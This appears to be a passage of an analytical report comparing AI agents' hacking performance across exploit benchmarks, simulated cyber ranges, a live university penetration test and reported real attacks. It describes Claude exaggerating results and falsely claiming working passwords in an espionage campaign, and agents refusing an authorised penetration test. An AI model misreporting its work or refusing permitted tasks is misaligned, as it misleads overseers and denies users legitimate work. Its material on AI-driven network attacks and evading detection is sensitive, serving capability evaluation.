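| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Reaches memory information outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $204 | $51 | $28 | $30 |

Counting only crashes would understate Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, which was 37 to 27 on crashes but 18 to 0 on complete exploits. The sandbox caused Mythos Preview's largest drop, from 35 flaws to 21, and stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 completely. GPT-5.5 lost more flaws before the sandbox than at it. It reached the sandbox on 13 flaws and got past it on two. When it ran in Codex, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, so a better harness helped it a little.

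ExploitBench also avoids some of the problems with flags. Its grader chooses new random values each time and checks whether the agent can read, change or control the program, so there is no stored flag to find or copy. An agent could still remember a published exploit for one of these flaws, but it would have to make that exploit work on the test version.

The results seem to conflict with the claim by Macaulay and colleagues that models are unexpectedly strong at browser exploitation. CTF browser challenges may be easier, because their designers can plant a simple flaw or leave out a protection. The contestants could also help their agents.

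GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, the set of 898 real vulnerabilities mentioned in the first section, than on ExploitBench. According to a repost on traeai, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes in ExploitGym's main test, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview, 54 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Protections may explain the difference between the two benchmarks. The 157 matches Mythos Preview's result with standard protections switched off, so the other ExploitGym scores probably come from the same setting, while the sandbox stayed on in ExploitBench.

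Agents on ExploitGym often broke into a program through a different flaw than the one they were given. A judge removed those cases from the official score, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the score may understate how many of the programs an agent could break into.

AI agents' skills at finding flaws and exploiting them can also improve at different rates. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. This fits the view that exploit development benefits from specific training, but the two models may differ in other ways.

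The newest results show continued progress. In the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026, the leading American models fully exploited about half of the flaws in a similar set. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), so the set is still hard enough to distinguish the strongest models.

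## Whether success carries over to simulated company networks

Breaking into one program is usually only the start of an attack on a company. The intruder still has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine. Testers study these longer attacks on simulated networks, or cyber ranges. By December 2026, two models had completed AISI's hardest range in every run that reached its end, although the range had no security team to respond. CTF scores, which come from single tasks, separate strong models from weak ones on these ranges, but two models with similar scores can perform very differently.

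AISI started with public CTF challenges and then built its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring on real networks.

### How errors add up over a long attack

The chain formula from the first section multiplies the chances of success at each step. For an agent that completes each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it gives

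0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

The agent would finish about 19% of its runs and complete about 15 steps on average before its first failure. An agent that averages only half the steps may therefore still finish some runs.

Real agents can often retry, which greatly changes the result. The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success.

| Chance that one try succeeds | After a failed try | Chance of completing 32 steps |
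|---|---|---|
| 95% | The run ends | 19% |
| 95% | The agent can try each step once more | 92% |
| 95% | The agent can keep trying, but one failure in ten ends the run | 85% |
| 70% | The run ends | 0.001% |
| 70% | The agent gets up to three tries per step | 42% |
| 70% | The agent can keep trying without limit | 100% |

In the last row, the agent needs about 46 tries on average to complete the 32 steps. An agent that fails on nearly a third of its tries can therefore finish a long attack if its failures are harmless and its token budget is large enough.

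Retries help much less when the agent lacks a skill or a piece of information. If it always completes 31 of the 32 steps but has only a 19% chance of ever completing the remaining one, it finishes 19% of its runs however often it retries that step. To retry, the agent also has to notice that something went wrong. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix their own errors. Sometimes a model's commands no longer match the state of the network. Short tasks usually end before such mistakes have consequences.

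### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave recent models up to 100 million tokens per run, twice the limit for its hardest CTF tasks.

| Model | Attempts | Completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
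| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 10 | 6 | – |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the GPT-5.5 result, and Shah (2026) reports the newer version's result in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

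Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be due to chance. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is better supported because the average number of steps also rose.

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is close to the 15 expected from an agent that has a 95% chance of completing each step and can't retry. Such an agent would have a 12% chance of not finishing in any of ten attempts. The average therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 failed at different steps or kept getting stuck on the same one. If it kept getting stuck on the same step, a small improvement in one skill could have taken it much further.

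AISI gave the older models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o only 10 million tokens per run, and gave several later models just five runs at the full 100 million. But GPT-4o's progress levelled off early, according to The Decoder, so a larger token budget would probably not have helped it much.

The range soon became easy for the leading models. By the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps on what appears to be the same network.

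AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders, few of the usual defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

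### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the goal.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing Windows accounts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent started on a separate Linux machine with network access but no company login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

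| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut it short. The agents had no internet access during any of the runs, so they could not look up help.

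Some coverage makes the newer model seem faster than it usually is. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long.

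These results are much more consistent than those on The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but not with the 30% or 60% seen there. Despite its experience with the earlier ranges, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy.

The success is also more informative because the range had no planted route. On most ranges, an agent can assume that the designers left a way through. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

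### What the Zero Energy result depends on

Several conditions of the test limit what it says about real networks.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | The public versions have protections against helping with attacks |
| A router misconfiguration gave the models access to internal systems from the start | They could skip the work of getting in from outside |
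| No person or AI system responded to the attack | Nobody investigated alerts or disconnected machines |
| Some Windows protections were off, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets | The attack had fewer obstacles |
| The software updates dated from before September 2026 | Flaws fixed since then may have been open |
| The goal was narrow: to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password | The agents did not have to steal or damage company data |
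| The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises | Most organisations use cloud services, and this one had none |

The unintended access may matter most. It meant that the models started inside the network, a setup known as assumed compromise. They had no passwords, but they did not have to take over an outward-facing machine first. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do from inside such a network, but says little about whether they could get in. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from both inside and outside the network.

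The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the Astra models' success, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have had the same advantage and failed every time.

The effect of the network's small size is harder to judge. The network had no real users, who make mistakes, and no old, forgotten systems, which often have known flaws. A larger network with both could be easier to break into. It could also be harder, because the agent would have to search many more machines and read more irrelevant information.

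AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or help from a person might improve the results. This is a reasonable description of what the models can do under the test's conditions, but their success rate could be lower on a corrected version, because fixing the router and switching on the missing protections would make the task harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

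### CTF scores and range results for the same models

An agent can do very well on CTF challenges and still fail to finish a range. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench in single attempts, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). On the range The Last Ones, the same model completed half the steps on average and never finished.

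There were earlier signs of this gap at a competition in April 2025. Teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and performed about as well as the human teams on them, but people did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps. This is the organiser's account, from Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

Ranges were harder than CTF challenges in these comparisons, but a harder test can still rank models in the same order. The two kinds of test gave roughly the same ranking for the leading models of spring 2026. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest CTF tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the difference between two figures AISI has given for Mythos Preview, 68.6% and 73%. On the range The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview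 each succeeded three times in ten.

Open-weight models' results differ more between CTF-style tasks and simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's CTF-style tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated network, so its CTF score would have overestimated its network performance by one model generation.

Results also vary greatly between ranges, so a single score can't summarize how well a model does on them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on three kinds of range, all without defenders. It took full control of all the professional and military training networks they tried, and captured 52% of the flags on a commercial practice network with 15 machines. On eight networks from an open-source collection, it captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%.

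The order is surprising, since the military-grade networks should be the most realistic and perhaps the hardest. This may be partly because the agent had only 60 minutes on the open-source networks and no time limit on the others. The professional ranges also measured success by the number of machines under the agent's control instead of flags. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to some of these networks, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%.

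### Whether CTF rank predicts range rank

Two projects tested several models on both single targets and ranges. The older one, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), includes Cybench and ten cyber ranges. Four models have results on both. Two of them, alias1 and alias0, come from Alias Robotics, the company that created CAIBench.

| Model | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
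|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 14% | 30% |

The weakest model comes last on both tests, but GPT-5 goes from third on Cybench to first on the ranges, and the rank correlation is only about 0.3. However, GPT-5 solved only about one fewer Cybench challenge than alias1 and one more range. With four models and such small differences, there is too little evidence to tell whether CTF rank predicts range rank.

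All four models also did better on the ranges than on Cybench, which seems to contradict AISI's results. This is probably because these ranges are much easier. All ten come from public sources, and most appear to involve only one machine. The agents also had a different set-up on the ranges and were apparently allowed twice as many steps as on Cybench.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that performance drops to success rates of 20–40% on complex tasks, based on attack-and-defence matches between two AI teams. In one set of ten matches against GPT-5, alias1 won two, tied four and lost four. A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the team, and it might not change at all if both teams became twice as good. It therefore cannot be compared with a success rate on Cybench.

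*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. They tested six models on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Each web task has a single target, like a CTF challenge, but the agent receives only a web address and has to find the flaws itself. Agents could take up to 150 steps on a web application and 500 on a network, with a two-hour limit for either.

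The table shows the average success rate over three attempts, followed by the share of targets solved in at least one of them.

| Model | Web flaws: average | Web flaws: any of three | Networks: average | Networks: any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
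| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Ranked by average success rate, the models fall in almost the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation is only 0.61 for the single-attempt scores that Liu and colleagues also report. On those scores, Opus 4.7 is second on web flaws but ties for fourth on the networks. The percentages imply about 41 scored machines, so each machine is worth 2.4 points, and luck in a single attempt can easily change a model's rank. Some apparent disagreements between CTF and range rankings may therefore disappear with more runs.

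Even if models ranked in the same order on both tests, the gaps between them could differ in size. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 1.5 points on web flaws and by almost 17 points on the networks. Part of this gap may come from the harnesses, because GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so its network score is based on fewer attempts.

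The experiment covers six models released at about the same time. Models from several years would probably show a high correlation, because newer models are better at both kinds of task. But somebody choosing between two current models needs to know whether CTF scores can distinguish models of similar strength, and six is a small sample for answering that.

### Where agents get stuck on a network

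On Liu and colleagues' networks, 113 of the 156 machines were decoys. Agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would first pick out the machines most likely to be useful. CTF challenges rarely test this judgement because the solver already knows that the target can be broken into.

Agents also failed to collect information they would need later. In one network, passwords on a company wiki gave access to two other systems. Agents took control of the wiki's server but did not search it systematically, so they never reached those systems. PentestGPT v2, the specialised agent that did well in earlier comparisons, also failed here. Its memory can store passwords for later use, but the agent has to look for them first.

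Hints had a limited effect. Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the network in one version of the test, and added details of specific weaknesses in another. The map alone did little to help several models. With the details too, the average share of machines GPT-5.5 controlled rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Agents therefore struggled both to find weaknesses and to use what they had found in the right order. On the web applications, similar hints doubled GPT-5.5's success rate to 33.0%.

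Results varied a lot between runs of the same model. In one run, GPT-5.5 attacked a server with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another it wrote its own program and succeeded. Across three runs, it took over about 18 different machines but averaged only 13 per run. An agent that recovered from failures more reliably might have taken over all of them in a single run.

### How small gains on single tasks become large ones

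Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test whether models can combine skills. To create the scenarios, Irregular studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced, and builds new environments where the agent faces similar choices. The ten scenarios are private, so their solutions should not be in any model's training data. Some include simulated employees or monitoring tools that react to the agent. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation and that its measurements of how errors build up are still coarse.

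Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on these scenarios and on 22 single-skill tasks. AISI tested the same two models on Zero Energy, so their results can be compared across three kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
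| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Astra led on two of three skills in the single-task tests, but its lead on longer attacks was much larger than those scores suggested. Its success rate on CyScenarioBench was more than twice Sol's, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

The chain calculation offers one explanation. An agent that succeeds at 94% of steps and cannot recover from a failed step completes a 21-step attack 27% of the time. At 97.5% per step, it completes the attack 59% of the time. The two models scored 27% and 59% on CyScenarioBench, but the number of steps was chosen to match those scores, and the real scenarios do not consist of equal, independent steps. A test with 22 single tasks could easily miss a 3.5-point difference in per-step success, especially when both models are close to the maximum.

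Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, although a model that fails only because of occasional errors should succeed now and then. It may have lacked a skill that the range requires and the single tasks do not, such as designing experiments to find a route that nobody deliberately put there. If so, more attempts would not have helped Sol much, and even a very precise CTF score would not have predicted the difference.

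## Whether success carries over to live organisations

AISI's hardest range had no staff watching it, so two of the four premises from the first section still need testing: that test targets resemble real ones, and that defenders would not change the outcome. The best evidence about real targets is a 2025 trial on a university's live network, where one AI system outscored nine of ten security professionals at finding flaws. The more limited evidence about defenders suggests that an active response can stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed.

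### What a live network adds

- Scale: most of the simulated networks described so far have a few dozen machines. The university network had about 8,000.
- Irrelevant systems: most machines on a large network lead nowhere useful, and an agent can spend its whole budget on them.
- Cloud identity services: many organisations pay an outside company to check their staff's logins, so an intruder who controls the organisation's own servers may not control its accounts.
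- Real users: people choose weak passwords and open malicious emails, but they also notice when something looks wrong.
- Monitoring: software raises alerts, and staff can investigate them and disconnect machines.
- No finish signal: the agent has to judge for itself whether a finding is real and whether to keep looking.

Scale and real users can make an attack easier as well as harder.

### The university trial

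In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. Seven of the networks' 12 sections were open to the internet, and the other five required the university's private connection. Most machines ran versions of Unix. The university checked for known flaws every month and required intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems.

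Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave them student-level accounts and asked them to work for at least ten hours over four days. The professionals competed against six existing agent set-ups and two versions of ARTEMIS, a system built for the trial.

ARTEMIS has a supervisor that gives tasks to other agents, often several at once, and writes new instructions for each task. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears its context and starts a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mix of five models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

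Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a finding that was merely informative. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, then

complexity = *D* + *E* if the participant exploited the flaw, and

complexity = *D* − 0.2*E* if the participant only confirmed that it existed.

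For a critical flaw with *D* = 3 and *E* = 5, a participant would get 16 points for exploiting it and 10 for confirming it. Oddly, when a participant only confirms a flaw, the rule gives fewer points the harder the flaw is to exploit.

| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
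| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 9 | Professional | 6 | 83% | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
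| 10 | Professional | 6 | 100% | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 12 | Professional | 4 | 75% | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| 13 | Professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

CyAgent is the agent from the original Cybench experiments. Three other set-ups found nothing and are not in the table. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while still exploring the network.

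The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, but it led the next professional by only 5.2 points. That is less than the severity points for one critical flaw, so a single extra finding could have changed the order. The gap between ARTEMIS and the other agents is much larger.

The agents were also less reliable. Going by the published percentages, 69 of the professionals' 71 submissions were valid, compared with 27 of the agents' 41. Someone has to check each false report, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

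### Cost and weaknesses

The mixed version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional penetration tester. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but came seventh. If spending was even over the run, the mixed version cost about $66 per valid finding and the GPT-5 version about $30. A professional paid $60 an hour would have cost about $87 per valid finding, at the group's average of 6.9 findings in ten hours. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, not the time of the researcher who watched each run. All the per-finding figures count minor and critical flaws equally.

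ARTEMIS was clearly weak at using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the page but could not operate it properly, so it reported some less serious problems and moved on. In another case, it reported a successful login because the server had answered normally, but a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the server had sent it back to the login page.

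Working through text commands helped ARTEMIS on one machine, an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its management page. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line and found a flaw that nobody else reported.

ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have started another agent to investigate. But the best professionals used a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere.

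To find out why ARTEMIS missed some flaws, Lin and colleagues gave its GPT-5 version hints about four of them. They used five levels of hint, from a detailed description to just the name of the machine, and allowed up to two hours per attempt. ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, but succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising signs of a flaw, not exploiting it. ARTEMIS had one attempt at each flaw per hint level, so the results are too noisy to show how much each level helped.

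### What the trial shows about transfer

CTF scores would not have predicted these results. On Cybench, with both agents using GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one challenge. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4. ARTEMIS did better there because of features such as session summaries and parallel agents, which add little to a short task on one machine.

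Success on simulated networks did not guarantee success on a live one either. Incalmo had worked on almost every simulated network with Claude Sonnet 4, but with GPT-5 it found no flaws at the university. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid list of tasks. Incalmo's designers built it for networks where the agent had a target to capture, whereas here it had to report as many flaws as possible. The change of task may therefore have mattered as much as the change of network.

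Some agents also stopped far too early. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, although the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their ten hours. In a CTF challenge, a missing flag shows that the work is unfinished, but the agents in this test had no sign of how much they had missed.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. However, the better version had a mix of supervisors as well as a different model for the other agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model strength. The difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent with GPT-5 is better evidence about the harness, though each ran only once.

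### Limits from permission and supervision

The university's IT staff knew about the trial and manually approved actions that the security systems flagged and that would normally have been blocked. The trial therefore cannot show whether ARTEMIS would have lasted ten hours against staff who were trying to remove it. The professionals had the same advantage, so this affects how ARTEMIS ranks against them less than it affects estimates of how dangerous it is.

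Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for a criminal. The rules prohibited phishing and anything likely to disrupt the university's services. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time, although none went outside the permitted systems. Participants had ten hours of active work, while most professional tests take one to two weeks.

The trial also measured how many flaws each participant found and how serious they were. An intruder, though, usually needs only one route to something valuable. An agent could score well by reporting many separate flaws without combining them into an attack on the university's most important data.

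Lin and colleagues say that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and the top-ranked professional had studied the public part of the network before the official start. The models date from 2025, and newer ones operate graphical interfaces much better, so the agents would probably rank higher if the trial were repeated. A repeat would not answer the question about defenders unless the IT staff behaved normally.

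### Scoring findings instead of flags

A flag-based test ends when the agent finds one particular weakness. A company that pays for a penetration test wants to know about all of them, and it does not want to spend days checking false reports. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way to score agents on this broader task:

1. Security experts list the known flaws in the target.
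2. The agent reports everything it finds.
3. A language model compares each report with the list and marks every flaw it might describe.
4. A matching algorithm pairs reports with flaws so that each flaw counts at most once.

The last step stops an agent from earning extra credit by describing one flaw several times. It also credits vague reports fairly. If report A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2 but report B could describe only flaw 1, the algorithm assigns A to flaw 2 and B to flaw 1, so the agent gets credit for both.

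The two main measures are precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of known flaws that the agent reported. If a target has 20 known flaws and an agent reports ten, of which eight are real, the agent's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

Conde and colleagues also combine the findings from repeated runs, because companies test the same systems again and again. Suppose the same agent runs a second time and again reports eight real flaws and two false ones. The combined result depends on the overlap:

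- If five of the real flaws and both false reports are new, the agent has found 13 real flaws and made four false reports. Recall rises to 65% and precision falls slightly, to 76%.
- If only the false reports are new, the agent still has eight real flaws but now has four false reports. Recall stays at 40% and precision falls to 67%.

A single-run average would be the same in both cases.

No expert list is complete, so an agent may report a real flaw that the list leaves out. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review reports that match nothing on the list, add any real flaws to it and rescore the earlier runs.

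### What the new scoring found

Conde and colleagues tried their method on three web applications with 108 known flaws. They tested two specialised systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each of the nine set-ups three times. A language model matched reports to flaws, and they checked its decisions against experts' on 50 reports. It made about one mistake on average.

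Every set-up missed many of the known flaws in a single run. Some made fewer false reports but missed more flaws, so the best choice depends on whether a company cares more about finding flaws or about spending less time checking reports.

Repeating the runs helped some set-ups much more than others. With Claude Sonnet, Strix nearly doubled its recall over three runs and remained fairly precise. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false reports that its combined score was lower than its average single-run score. The measure used for these scores gives extra weight to precision. The overall ranking of the set-ups changed little.

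Experts identified 20 flaws in one of the three applications, an XBOW challenge. A flag would show that an agent had exploited one route, but it would give no information about the other flaws, some of which the challenge's author had not intended.

Despite its title, the study does not measure performance in the wild, because all three applications are deliberately vulnerable and none had defenders. Conde and colleagues did not check whether agents with higher scores do better for real clients, which would be the most direct test of their method. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a penetration-testing company, so they have practical experience of what clients need and a commercial interest in how people compare such systems.

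### Tests with active defenders

Both of these studies leave out a hostile response, as do most of AISI's ranges.

Penalising an agent for setting off alerts could change the results greatly. The previous section showed that an agent can complete a long attack despite frequent mistakes if it can keep retrying. The table extends that calculation to a network where each failed attempt has some chance of alerting defenders, who then end the attack. As before, the calculation assumes 32 steps and independent attempts.

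| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts | Agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 92% |
| 10% | 26% | 85% |
| 20% | 7% | 72% |

The two agents look equally good at finishing the attack on a range without defenders, but the more accurate agent does much better when defenders are even slightly alert. Real defenders can also notice successful steps, so the table probably overstates the attacker's chances.

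Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments with AI defenders also suggest that detection and response can change the outcome of an attack. The attacker's success rate ranged from 0% to 55%, so the effect must depend heavily on the network and the defender. An AI defender that reacts within seconds is also a poor model of an organisation whose staff read their alerts the next morning.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* argues that tests without defenders severely underestimate real-world risk. But the attacker succeeded less often when defenders were present, which suggests that tests without them overestimate the risk, at least for a well-defended organisation. Alias Robotics develops security AI, so it benefits if organisations decide they need automated defences.

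Conde and colleagues also describe a benchmark called PACEbench, which adds distracting systems and active defences but still scores agents by flags.

GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on long attacks but was hardly better at evading detection in Irregular's single-task tests. This is a reason not to assume that better hackers are also harder to catch. With so few tasks, the tests could have missed a modest improvement, but they give no sign that evasion improved as quickly as the other skills.

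In their RAND study, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A useful test would therefore have to run each agent against several levels of defence. It would also have to account for the help defenders get from AI, which tests of attackers alone leave out.

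### Evidence from real attacks

Real attacks involve live targets and defenders, which most tests lack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

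Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. These decisions may have mattered more than their number suggests, since people chose the targets. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it did not. The agents in the university trial made similar mistakes, which suggests that false findings are a problem for intruders as well as for professional testers.

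The campaign shows that an agent with some human direction could break into real organisations in 2025. It does not give a reliable success rate, because Anthropic could count only the activity it detected on its own service, and the attackers had chosen the organisations for their own reasons.

More recent reports suggest that attacks of this kind are becoming common. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions also involved AI, and Engadget reports that some of the department's online services were down for days.

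These reports are weaker evidence about autonomous agents than they may seem. "AI-assisted" could describe anything from an agent that carries out most of an attack to a criminal who asks a chatbot to improve an email. The number of reports also rises when organisations get better at recognising AI use or more willing to disclose it.

Uncounted failures are an even bigger problem. Ten known break-ins could come from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate or from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. The agents in the first case would be far more capable, but the public would see ten victims either way. The number of victims still matters to an organisation deciding how much to spend on security, because an agent that is cheap to run can attack thousands of organisations and needs to succeed against only a few.

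That fits NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not change what attackers want.

### The UK cyber agency's reading of Zero Energy

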